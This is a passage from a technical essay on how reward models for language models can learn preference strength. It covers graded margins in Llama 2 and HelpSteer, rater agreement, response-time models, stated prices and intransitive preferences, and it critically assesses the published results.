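Meta's gains from the margin were small. On held-out comparisons, *Llama 2* reports an accuracy of 62.5% without a margin, 63.0% with the small margins and 62.9% with the large ones. The large margins helped most on "significantly better" pairs, raising accuracy from 79.1% to 80.7%, and slightly lowered it on "negligibly better" ones. They also pushed the scores towards two clusters, one high and one low, which Meta noted could be a problem for reinforcement learning. For Llama 3, Meta dropped the margin but still used the grades to filter pairs. According to Liu,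 Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Meta kept only pairs with the top two grades and treated those grades as the same.

The HelpSteer2 study compared more methods on the same prompts and responses. Raters scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and four other qualities before comparing it with another, so Wang and colleagues could train on either the ratings or the preferences. They used 6,766 pairs and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and tested the results on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must give the better of two responses a higher score.

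| Training method | Overall | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Scaled, starting from the regression model | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
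| The same, with the change in weights extrapolated | 94.1 | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between preferences and ratings matters little as long as training uses the strength of the preferences. The best model used both kinds of label, and each seems to add something. The preference grades correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two responses' helpfulness ratings, but raters had a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings.

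The case for the scaled loss over the margin is weaker. The overall RewardBench score is the average of four categories, and the margin's gain of 4.1 points on safety nearly cancelled its losses on reasoning and harder chat, so a different mix of tasks could reverse the ranking. In DPO, the ordinary, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on a benchmark of difficult prompts, each plus or minus about 3 points. Wang and colleagues stopped using RewardBench in the HelpSteer3 paper because the best models exceeded 95% and some tasks contained giveaways, such as a box around the final answer in the preferred solutions to maths problems.

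Afsharrad and colleagues repeated the comparison with three smaller models, trained on HelpSteer2 or HelpSteer3 and tested on RewardBench and a harder benchmark, which gave 12 average scores for each method. The threshold model, with the same thresholds in both directions, scored highest in 7 of the 12. The scaled loss scored higher than the margin in 7 and lower in 5. In the combination closest to the original study, a Llama model trained on HelpSteer2 and tested on RewardBench, the margin scored 80.2 and the scaled loss 75.7.

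Each of these scores comes from a single training run, and another of their experiments suggests how much runs vary. They randomly moved training labels one step up or down. The threshold model scored 84.3 with clean labels, 80.8 with three quarters of the labels moved, and 84.6 with all of them moved. Moving fewer labels should not do more harm, so the drop to 80.8 is probably due to chance, and it is as large as many of the differences between methods. The experiment also shows that the exact grade hardly matters on RewardBench, which tests only the order of the scores.

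Predicting the grade is a better test of whether the gaps are the right size. On held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, the threshold model predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time and came within one step 72.5% of the time. Always predicting "no preference" would score about 22% and 55%, judging by the shares of each label in the full dataset. The model has learned something about strength, but not much. It did better on HelpSteer3, with about 55% exact and 85% within one step.

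For comparison, Afsharrad and colleagues fitted thresholds to models already trained with the other graded losses. None of these models got more than 16.1% of labels exactly right, which is worse than always predicting "no preference". This is probably because they fitted the thresholds to the training pairs, which the models had partly memorised, so the comparison likely exaggerates the benefit of learning scores and thresholds together.

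They also report that when the threshold model ranks two responses wrongly, the average gap in reward scores is 0.5, compared with 3.8 for ordinary Bradley-Terry. But the threshold model's training penalises large thresholds, which keeps all its reward scores small. A fair comparison would first put the two models' scores on the same scale.

### What filtering does to agreement

NVIDIA's filters raised agreement among the HelpSteer2 raters, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, from 0.489 to 0.878. This measure is 0 for chance agreement and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Removing outlying judgments and widely split pairs raised it to 0.843, and dropping pairs whose average judgment rounded to zero added the rest.

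Raters who answered at random could score almost as high. If three people chose uniformly at random among the six grades for every pair, both filters together would keep only the pairs on which all three favoured the same response, which is a quarter of them. Kappa among these pairs would be 0.86, or 0.77 if "A slightly better" and "B slightly better" count as one step apart instead of two. With five random raters, the filter for wide disagreement would never remove a pair, because at least three must favour the same response, and their grades would be within two steps of one another.

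The 0.878 therefore reflects the filter more than the raters. The raw figure of 0.489, which Wang and colleagues call moderate, is the one that measures how well people agree on direction and strength. HelpSteer3-Preference, which had more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions, reports 0.890 after similar filtering, so that figure needs the same caution.

The filter also affects the evidence that stated strength predicts other raters' choices. In Khorasani and colleagues' audit of HelpSteer3, the held-out rater always sided with the others when their average strength was above 1.5. But NVIDIA had kept only three judgments per pair, all within two steps of each other. If two raters say that A is "better", a score of 2, the third score can't be below 0, and 0 was not an option, so the third rater must favour A too. The third rater can disagree only when the other two both say "slightly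 better".

The audit's numbers are consistent with data that had already passed this filter. The audit tested 7,165 held-out judgments from 2,467 pairs and found 118 disagreements. These totals are exactly what would result if each pair had three judgments, with one rater dissenting on 118 pairs and none on the other 2,349. If the data was filtered, random raters would have produced the same perfect agreement, so that agreement is not evidence that stronger preferences are more reliable.

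Meta's results are better evidence that grades contain information about how predictable a choice is. The Llama 2 reward model trained without margins was not given the grades, yet it predicted the rater's choice 79.1% of the time for pairs graded "significantly better", 66.9% for "better", 59.8% for "slightly better" and 54.5% for "negligibly better".

### Whether "much better" has one meaning

Training on grades from many people assumes they use terms like "slightly better" and "much better" in the same way. In HelpSteer3, raters from Scale AI judged the general, science and coding questions, and most often graded one response "better". Raters from another company, Translated, judged the multilingual questions, and their average preferences were most often close to zero.

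Wang and colleagues suggest two explanations. Scale AI may have trained its raters to give stronger judgments, or the multilingual questions may have been easier, since they came from ShareGPT, an older collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. Neither explanation fits all the data. Scale AI's raters also judged HelpSteer2, where preferences peaked at zero. The coding questions also came from ShareGPT, and raters' preferences on them were strong.

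Meta's preference data suggest that grades have at least some fixed meaning. Over 14 batches, as the models improved, the share of "negligibly better" labels rose sharply and the share of "significantly better" labels fell. If raters had graded each pair only relative to others they had recently seen, the shares should have stayed much the same. Meta was also adding raters and asking for more complex prompts, so better models may not be the only cause.

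Liu and colleagues propose telling raters in the instructions that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. The soft-label loss could then use 0.75 directly, and it would recover the true share of preferences as long as raters' labels were right on average. But the grade would then measure how many people prefer a response, not how strongly they prefer it. Nearly everyone prefers correct spelling, so a rater who followed the instructions would have to grade the corrected version above "slightly better", however little the mistake mattered.

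A grade may also mean different things on different prompts. Khorasani and colleagues allow for this in their variant of DPO, which divides by a scale $q$ predicted from the prompt:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\Delta - \tau m}{q}\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the implicit reward gap in DPO, $m$ is the grade from 1 to 3, and $\tau$ is a fixed number that converts grades into reward. In this version, "much better" requires the same reward gap on every prompt. A second version divides only $\Delta$ by $q$, so "much better" requires a larger gap on noisier prompts. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the first version beat ordinary DPO on 55.8% of 800 prompts and the second on 53.3%. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the first won on 55.9% and the second on 56.9%. The results therefore don't settle whether a rater's grade corresponds to a fixed reward gap or to one that grows with the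 noise.

To estimate $q$, they trained five pilot models, each on four fifths of the prompts, and compared the reward gaps on the remaining prompts with the stated grades. They then fitted one network to all these differences and limited its predictions to between half and twice the average. For the larger model, training with margins alone won 54.8% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, and adding the prompt scale raised this only to 55.8%. The scale made a large difference only when they also divided each response's implicit reward by the response's length. They prove that variation in length can produce different scales on prompts that are otherwise alike, which is another reason not to read the predicted scale as a measure of noise.

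Developers who use margins or weights of 1, 2 and 3 also assume that the steps between grades are equal, but the Llama 2 accuracies suggest they are not. In log-odds, the unit of a Bradley-Terry gap, the accuracies are 0.18, 0.40, 0.70 and 1.33 from the weakest grade to the strongest, so the top step is about twice as large as the one below it. In HelpSteer2, slight preferences most often corresponded to a one-point difference in helpfulness ratings, and 93.4% of strong preferences corresponded to a difference of three or four points. That fits weights of 1 and 3 fairly well, but only if the steps between ratings are equal.

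Models with learned thresholds don't have to assume equal steps, since training can make the range for "better" wider or narrower than the range for "slightly better". But these models measure the ranges in units of noise, as Fechner did with sensations. If raters apply "slightly better" very consistently and "better" erratically, the range for "better" will look narrow even if it covers a large difference in quality. Grades alone can't show whether a range is narrow because the difference in quality is small or because raters used the label inconsistently.

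## Response times, prices and magnitude estimates

Grades such as "slightly better" are coarse, and nobody knows how large the steps between them are. Response times, numerical estimates and prices are continuous, so they could in principle show that one preference is twice as strong as another. Response times also require no extra work from raters, because the interface can record them automatically.

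### Choice as a build-up of evidence

People generally take longer to choose when they value the options about equally. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, trace this finding through decades of experiments, from choosing favourite colours to judging which of two numbers is larger. For example, people take longer to say that 6 is larger than 5 than to say that 9 is larger than 1.

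The drift-diffusion model describes both what people choose and how long they take to choose. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple version in which a rater gathers evidence about responses A and B. The evidence starts at zero and moves randomly, with a constant average rate $v$, called the drift. The rater picks A if the evidence first reaches an upper boundary at $b$, and B if it first reaches a lower boundary at $-b$. A stronger preference means a larger drift. A more cautious rater has a larger $b$, and so chooses more slowly but more consistently.

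The probability of picking A is $\sigma(2bv)$, which is the Bradley-Terry model with a reward gap of $2bv$. The drift-diffusion model therefore makes the same predictions about choices as Bradley-Terry, and it also predicts response times.

To recover the drift, let $c$ be 1 if the rater picks A and −1 if the rater picks B, and let $T$ be the time taken. When the rater decides, the evidence is at $b$ or $-b$, so its average is $b$ times the average choice. The random movements average out to zero, so the average evidence must also equal the drift multiplied by the average time. Setting the two equal gives

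$$b\,\mathbb{E}[c] = v\,\mathbb{E}[T], \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{v}{b} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[c]}{\mathbb{E}[T]}$$

The table shows the predictions for a boundary of 1.

| Drift | Share picking the better response | Average choice | Average time | Average choice divided by average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 3 | 99.75% | 0.995 | 0.33 | 3 |
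| 6 | 99.999% | 1.00 | 0.17 | 6 |

Response times add the most information when choices are nearly unanimous, because the choices then barely distinguish strong preferences from stronger ones. If two pairs have drifts of 3 and 6, more than 99.7% of choices favour the better response in each, but the average response time halves from 0.33 to 0.17. If raters judged each pair ten times, they would probably be unanimous on both, while the difference in average time would be about 2.6 times its standard error.

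However, drift, like a reward gap, is still measured relative to noise, so multiplying the drift, the boundary and the random movements by ten changes no choice or response time. Speed may also depend on how easy a difference is to find. If raters spot a spelling error faster than a wrong dose, the model's estimate of preference strength will be higher for the spelling.

### What times reveal without the full model

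Alós-Ferrer and colleagues worked out what response times can show under weaker assumptions. In their model, the difference in utility between two options varies from one occasion to the next. On each occasion, the person picks whichever option seems better, and picks faster when the difference is larger.

Suppose A seems better by 1 point on 60% of occasions and B seems better by 4 points on the other 40%. The person picks A more often, but the average difference is $0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 4 = -1.0$, which favours B. We cannot rule out such a case from choices alone unless we assume something about the shape of the noise. Response times can help because the person would be faster when choosing B.

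Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that A has at least as high an average utility as B if, at every cut-off time, the person has picked A at least as often as B. With $p$ for the share of choices that go to A, and $F_A(t)$ and $F_B(t)$ for the shares of A and B choices made by time $t$, the condition is

$$p\,F_A(t) \ge (1-p)\,F_B(t) \quad \text{for all } t$$

In the example, B is ahead at early cut-offs, so the condition fails and the method draws no conclusion.

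If the noise is symmetric, researchers can also use response times to compare the strength of preference in two pairs. Suppose a rater picks Z over A 80% of the time. The momentary difference between Z and A then falls below zero on 20% of occasions and, by symmetry, exceeds twice its average on another 20%. The choices made when it exceeds twice its average are the fastest quarter of the rater's choices of Z, since 20% is a quarter of 80%. The slowest time in that quarter therefore corresponds to twice the average difference.

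The same calculation for Z and B uses a different percentile, which depends on how often the rater picks Z over B. The pair with the shorter time has the larger difference in utility. If the rater prefers Z to A by less than they prefer Z to B, they must prefer A to B, even though they have never compared the two.

This calculation assumes that a given difference in utility takes the same time to judge in both pairs. It also needs more data as choices become more reliable. When 99% of choices favour one response, the relevant percentile is the fastest 1 in 99, and a handful of judgments is too few to estimate it.

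A third result assumes, as Bradley-Terry does, that the noise has the same distribution for every pair. Choices and response times on two pairs then predict the exact choice probability for a third pair. The published version of the paper, *Time Will Tell* (2021), reports "remarkable prediction accuracy" from applying these methods to data.

### Algorithms that learn from times

Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) developed a method that works with the drift-diffusion model and several alternatives in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*. They point out that many experiments already record the necessary time stamps, even when nobody planned to study response times.

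Li and colleagues used response times to find a person's favourite option within a fixed total time. Their algorithm asks about pairs of options, estimates how much the person values each feature of an option, and drops the worst options in stages. They fitted the drift-diffusion model to participants in three datasets and then simulated new answers from the fitted models. Using response times reduced errors on all three datasets. Because the simulated participants followed the drift-diffusion model by construction, this is weaker evidence that the method would work on real people.

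Li and colleagues also tried learning from choices alone while concentrating on pairs that seemed close in value. This did worse than spreading the questions more evenly, partly because people take longest over close pairs. Following Sun, Shen and Ton's advice to compare responses that are fairly close in reward therefore costs developers more if they pay raters by the hour.

Dividing average choice by average time is difficult with a typical preference dataset, because most pairs have only one judgment. A network can predict the average time for each pair, but its errors would carry over to the reward. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) introduces a loss that reduces the effect of these errors. It starts with a rough estimate of the reward gap, which can come from choices alone, and uses the recorded times to correct it. If the rough gap is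 20% too small and the predicted time is 10% too long, the corrected gap is only about 2% too small, whereas dividing the average choice by the predicted time would make it 9% too small.

When reward is a weighted sum of known features, the error from learning on choices alone can provably grow exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error from learning on choices and response times grows much more slowly. Tests of the response-time loss used synthetic and partly synthetic data, including preferences between images.

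Response times could also help developers pool raters who disagree. In an earlier example, 60% of raters prefer A by 3 points and 40% prefer B by 10. Choices alone give a reward gap of +0.29, although the average preference is −2.2. With a boundary of 1, the drifts for the two groups are 1.5 and −5. Dividing the pooled average choice by the pooled average time gives 0.32, which corresponds to a reward gap of +0.65. The estimate still favours A because the larger group decides more slowly and so contributes most of the total time.

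*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) solves this by weighting each choice according to its response time before averaging. For a boundary of 1, its formula gives a weight of 4.0 to a choice made at time 0.2, 0.69 to one made at 0.6, and 0.16 to one made at 1.0. If choices of B count as negative, the weighted average converges to the average drift, even when each anonymous rater makes only one choice. In theory, this removes the loss of average utility that Gölz and colleagues proved unavoidable with choices alone.

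The method estimates the boundary from the data but assumes that all raters share it. If some raters are hasty, their quick choices will look like strong preferences and receive too much weight. Comparing strength of preference between people therefore remains difficult with response times, because the comparison assumes that raters are equally cautious instead of assuming that their choices are equally noisy.

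Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. They compared its estimates with an average of preferences fitted to each participant separately. The method scored about 0.998 on a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for choices alone. The gain was small because the estimates from choices alone were already almost perfect.

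Sun, Xu and Wei (*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, 2026) study a network that predicts a new rater's choices from a few examples. They prove that its predictions can remain wrong even with unlimited binary choices, and that adding response times solves the problem. The proof for choices alone covers a very simple network with one layer of linear attention. A more flexible network might succeed without response times, given Gölz and colleagues' point about repeated choices by one person.

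### Reading time and rater speed

Raters must read language model responses before comparing them. At 240 words a minute, two 60-word responses take 30 seconds to read and two 600-word responses take five minutes. The time spent deciding may be only a small part of the total time in either case.

Even a constant delay can hide differences in strength. If we add 1 to both average times in the example with drifts of 3 and 6, dividing average choice by average time gives 0.75 and 0.86. One preference is still twice as strong as the other, but it now appears only 15% stronger. If the responses in the stronger pair also take 0.5 longer to read, its ratio falls to 0.60 and it appears to be the weaker preference.

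Li and colleagues found in simulations that leaving this delay in the data made little difference. Sawarni and colleagues treat the delay as known in their main analysis, but acknowledge that it may depend on the text in language tasks. Raters also differ in reading speed, and crowdworkers may pause to do something else.

*ResponseRank* tries to avoid these problems by comparing times only within groups of similar judgments, such as those by the same rater. Within each group, it ranks comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give faster choices wider reward gaps. Only the order of the times matters, so a rater who took twice as long over everything would produce the same ranking.

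For two comparisons in a group, with gaps $s_1$ and $s_2$, the probability of the observed ranking is

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1} \times \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}$$

where comparison 1 was faster. The number 1 in each denominator represents a gap of zero, which pushes both gaps to be positive. With gaps of 1.7 and 0.5, the probability is 42%. If we swap the gaps, so that the slower choice has the wider one, it falls to 17%. For a group with only one comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

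In tests with simulated response times, *ResponseRank* matched the Bradley-Terry model with 61% to 83% as much data. The simulation gave groups of judgments different speeds, as if they came from different raters. A method that assumed the same relation between response time and preference strength for every group did worse than Bradley-Terry.

Real response times were much less useful. They came from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared language model responses, with four judgments per pair. Models trained on these times performed poorly despite the grouping. Raters also had to grade their preferences, judge several qualities and give reasons, which may have obscured how long they spent choosing.

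The best language model result came from using agreement among raters instead of response times. Ranking pairs by how many of the four raters agreed raised the score on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley-Terry. Ranking them by stated strength raised it by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. In further experiments on simulated control tasks, the strength signal was the difference in true rewards, so those results do not test response times either.

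Agreement among raters is also an imperfect measure of preference strength, because nearly everyone agrees about a spelling error even if it matters little to them. The gain from using agreement shows that information beyond a single choice can improve a reward model, but not that the model has learned how much raters care. A better test of response times would use pairs of similar length, record when raters finish reading, and ask them no other questions before they choose.

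### Asking for numbers

In magnitude estimation, the method Stevens used for brightness and loudness, the experimenter usually gives a reference item a number, such as 10. Someone who finds another item three times as bright answers 30. Some experimenters let people choose their own starting number. Researchers usually average the logarithms of the answers, so that "twice" and "half" cancel out.

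Magnitude estimation needs no physical scale, so researchers have also used it for judgments that aren't sensory. In *The Measurement of Delinquency* (1964), the criminologists Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang used it to measure the seriousness of crimes. In 1996, Ellen Bard, Dan Robertson and Antonella Sorace applied it to the linguistic acceptability of sentences.

For language models, it makes more sense to estimate the size of improvements than the quality of single responses. Quality has no natural zero, so it is hard to say what "twice as good" means for a response, whereas an improvement can be measured from no improvement at all. Whitfill and Slocum set a reference improvement to 1 and asked labelers to value others relative to it. They combined these answers with prices in one dataset, so their results do not show how well the method works on its own.

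People also use numbers differently. Suppose one rater scores three improvements 10, 20 and 40, while another scores them 10, 14 and 20. The second rater's ratios are smaller. Rescaling the logarithms of the scores to a common spread would make the answers match, but it would also erase a real difference if the second rater sees the improvements as closer in value.

Even one person's numbers may not follow ordinary arithmetic. In 2000, Wolfgang Ellermeier and Günther Faulhaber asked listeners to adjust a tone until it was two, three or six times as loud as another tone. Doubling the loudness and then tripling the result should give the same tone as multiplying by six, but it generally did not. The order of doubling and tripling made little difference, which suggests that listeners had a consistent scale of loudness but that the numbers did not match the ratios on that scale.

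There is also little evidence that the extra freedom of magnitude estimation makes judgments more informative. Thomas Weskott and Gisbert Fanselow found in 2011 that magnitude estimates of sentence acceptability were no more informative than ratings on a seven-point scale or yes-or-no judgments. To be worth using for reward models, magnitude estimation would have to do better than graded comparisons, and nobody has shown that it does.

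### Paying for a better response

Prices give raters a familiar unit for stating how strongly they prefer a response. Whitfill and Slocum proved that error-free choices cannot settle every trade-off between prompts, then collected more than 25,000 judgments from five labelers to build a dataset called CardinalPrefs. The labelers compared responses from Arena and Anthropic's data and stated the most they would be happy to pay to get the better response instead of the worse one, though they never had to pay. Whitfill and Slocum reported that choosing and stating a price took about 6% to 10% longer than choosing alone.

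One high price, 6.34, was for an answer about data structures when the alternative was only a spreadsheet error message. A low price, 0.13, was for the more formal and informative of two accurate answers about the nuclear family. The labelers agreed about 67% of the time on a small set of shared examples.

Whitfill and Slocum modified DPO to use these prices. With $\Delta$ for the implicit reward gap and $w$ for the price, the loss is

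$$\mathcal{L} = (\Delta - w)^2$$

This loss is lowest when the gap equals the price, whereas the ordinary DPO loss has no such target.

The first experiment compared two models that differed on only three prompts, so labelers could also say which model they preferred overall. Ordinary DPO favours whichever model wins on at least two of the prompts, while the price version favours the one with the higher total price. In 401 cases, the price version selected the model that labelers preferred overall 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO.

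The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. The price version was right in 44 of these and ordinary DPO in 16. These counts overlap because both models counted as right when the labeler was indifferent, which apparently happened in 12 cases. The price version was therefore right in 32 of the 36 cases with a clear answer. This is good evidence that prices contain useful information about trade-offs, but the researchers had piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded one that looked promising, so the size of the advantage needs independent confirmation.

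A second experiment used scores from a reward model instead of human judgments. The version of DPO that learned from the size of the score differences achieved a 50% higher average reward than ordinary DPO. After 2,000 training steps, it already outperformed ordinary DPO trained for 14,000. Because these labels were exact by design, the experiment shows how much accurate information about preference strength could help, but it doesn't test whether people can provide it.

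The results of training a 7-billion-parameter model on the real prices were much weaker.

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | DPO with prices |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
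| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Whitfill and Slocum interpret the worse result on style as a sign that training on prices prioritizes more important differences. That fits the theory, but both methods picked the preferred response only slightly more often than chance. The style percentages also exactly match six and five correct answers out of nine, although larger samples could produce them too.

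The results depended heavily on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a weaker penalty, ordinary DPO picked the preferred response 50% of the time and the price version 65%, but with a stronger one both fell to 34%. These changes are larger than most of the differences in the table, so the real training runs are weak evidence for either method.

### Two tests of Bradley-Terry against prices

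Whitfill and Slocum also argue that Bradley-Terry measures preference strength badly and misses information that prices contain. On held-out pairs, the squared difference between the reward gap and the price was 55.9% smaller for the model trained on prices than for ordinary DPO.

But this test favours a model trained to minimise that same squared error. Suppose prices and DPO's reward gaps both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but are unrelated. The average squared error is then 2. A model that always predicts a gap of zero has an error of 1, which is 50% lower. A model can therefore greatly reduce squared error without learning anything about strength.

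A fairer test would first rescale both models' gaps to predict prices as well as possible, or measure only how well the gaps correlate with prices. The measure in *ResponseRank* is a correlation of this kind, using the absolute size of the gaps. Even then, the model trained on prices would have an advantage because it had learned the labelers' habits in naming prices. A test on something neither model was trained on, such as preferences between whole models, would be more convincing.

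The distribution of prices across the dataset is not evidence against the Bradley-Terry model, contrary to their other argument. They claim that the model implies a logistic distribution, whereas the actual prices are more concentrated around the centre and have thinner tails. Bradley-Terry makes the random error in each comparison logistic, but it assumes nothing about how reward gaps are spread across pairs, which depends on the prompts and responses that developers collect. If every pair had a reward gap of exactly 1, the distribution would be a single spike and the model could still be correct.

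### What economists have learned from stated prices

Economists have long asked people to price things that nobody sells, such as clean water or the survival of a species. This method, called contingent valuation, became controversial after economists used it to estimate environmental damage from the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill.

One concern is hypothetical bias, the tendency to state a higher price than one would really pay. Whitfill and Slocum cite a 2005 meta-analysis by James Murphy and colleagues as evidence that hypothetical and real prices are not very different. Across its 28 studies, the median ratio of hypothetical to real value was 1.35, but some studies found much larger ratios.

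Bias in stated prices can harm training if it varies between prompts, whereas a constant bias only rescales every reward gap equally. For example, labelers might price a spelling correction accurately but greatly overstate what they would pay for safer medical advice, because it sounds like something a responsible person should value.

Stated prices can also be insensitive to scope. In a 1993 study, William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups of people what they would pay to prevent the deaths of 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds. The average answers were about $80, $78 and $88. A labeler might likewise offer the same amount to correct one dangerous dose as to correct ten.

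Defenders of contingent valuation, including the economist Richard Carson, reply that in most surveys designed to test for scope, people do state higher prices for larger benefits. To set reward gaps from such prices, developers would also need the prices to be proportional to value, so that an improvement worth ten times as much gets ten times the price. They could check this by asking labelers to price two corrections separately and then together.

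Differences in wealth also affect prices. A student might offer 50 cents for an improvement that a lawyer would buy for $5, even if the student needs it more. Whitfill and Slocum reduce this problem by rescaling each labeler's prices, but rescaling cannot separate wealth from how much a labeler cares. Wealth matters less when one person's prices determine the trade-offs between prompts, since a dollar is worth the same to that person on each prompt.

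Labelers are usually pricing answers to someone else's questions. A labeler with no interest in programming might pay nothing for a correct answer about data structures, while the person who asked would pay a lot. Instructions could ask for the labeler's own price, the likely price to the user, or the value to everyone the answer affects. These can differ greatly for dangerous medical advice, and a developer has to decide which one the reward should measure.

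## Intransitive preferences

A reward model gives each response one score, whether raters supply choices, grades or prices. If A scores above B and B above C, then A must score above C. Preferences are intransitive if they break this rule, for example when raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that if no pair is exactly tied and the majority's preferences contain no cycle, some set of scores agrees with the majority on every pair.

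### Weak, moderate and strong transitivity

People often choose differently on different occasions, so researchers define transitivity by how often each option wins. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) sets out three standards for how often A should then beat C. Weak stochastic transitivity requires at least 50%. Moderate transitivity requires more than the smaller of the two shares, here 60%, unless all three shares are equal. Strong transitivity requires more than the larger share, here 70%.

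| A beats B | B beats C | A beats C | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 40% | No | No | No |
| 70% | 60% | 55% | Yes | No | No |
| 70% | 60% | 65% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 70% | 60% | 75% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Bradley-Terry model implies the strong form. The reward gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C, so it is larger than either, and a larger gap means a higher share of choices. By the product rule, the odds of A beating C are 7/3 × 3/2 = 3.5, or 78%, so even the last row of the table differs slightly from the model's prediction.

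Ordinary preferences can easily violate the strong form. In the earlier spelling example, 73% of raters pick the correctly spelled answer over an unrelated one. The strong form would require more than 99%, the share who pick it over its misspelled copy. The moderate form holds because 73% is more than the 72.5% who pick the misspelled copy over the unrelated answer.

Si explains that the weaker forms allow some pairs to be harder to compare than others, which amounts to giving each pair its own noise scale. Under the moderate form, this difficulty behaves like a distance, so the difficulty of comparing A with C cannot exceed the sum of the difficulties of comparing A with B and B with C. The weak form has no such limit. If the weak form holds, the responses have a consistent order, and a violation of the strong form affects only the size of the reward gaps.

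### How a cycle can arise

Some cycles are due to chance. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, observe that choices between three items are transitive unless they form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A rater who tosses a coin for each pair has eight equally likely sets of answers, two of which are cycles, and so has a one in four chance of producing a cycle.

Even raters with clear preferences produce cycles by chance. If a rater follows the Bradley-Terry model and prefers A to B 70% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and A to C 78% of the time, three independent choices will form a cycle 19% of the time. The product rule makes the two directions of the cycle equally likely. A count of cycles therefore means little unless it is compared with the number expected by chance, and a consistent excess in one direction is better evidence against the model.

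Pooling can also create cycles, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785. Suppose one rater ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority preference is cyclic although each rater is consistent.

Liu and colleagues estimate that such a cycle occurs in about 6% of all possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings of three responses. They also prove that the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. They conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences.

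That conclusion goes further than the proof. The proof assumes that each labeler draws a random ranking, in which response $i$ comes above response $j$ with probability $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i + \lambda_j)$, where the $\lambda$s are fixed positive weights. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, so a reward model could describe the whole population's preferences exactly. The cycles appear because the theorem is about majority votes in a panel of fixed size, which can differ from the population's preferences by chance. The theorem also counts a cycle anywhere among the responses, even among bad ones that no developer would want a model to write.

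### Tversky's gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky used five gambles to test whether a single person can have cyclic preferences.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as a shaded part of a wheel. Neighbouring gambles differ by 1/24 of the wheel, which is easy to ignore, so people may choose the larger prize and prefer A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to E. The difference in the chance of winning between A and E is too large to ignore, so the same people may choose E over A. Choosing by prize unless the chances differ noticeably is called a lexicographic semiorder. Unlike Luce's coffee drinker, who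 was indifferent between neighbouring cups, someone who follows Tversky's rule has a definite preference at every step.

A rater could use the same rule on language model responses. Given five drafts, each slightly less accurate but noticeably better written than the one before, the rater might choose the better-written draft in every neighbouring pair. The same rater might still prefer the first draft to the last, because the loss of accuracy between those two is obvious.

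Tversky tested 18 students in a preliminary session, selected eight who had shown some sign of cycles, and had them choose between each pair 20 times. Most of the eight produced the predicted cycle. In interviews afterwards, they did not realise their preferences were intransitive, and some firmly denied it. Because Tversky selected students who had already shown signs of cycles, the experiment shows that such cycles can occur, but not how common they are.

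In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne questioned even the first conclusion. They reanalysed the data with a more suitable statistical test and found a significant violation of weak transitivity in only one of the eight students.

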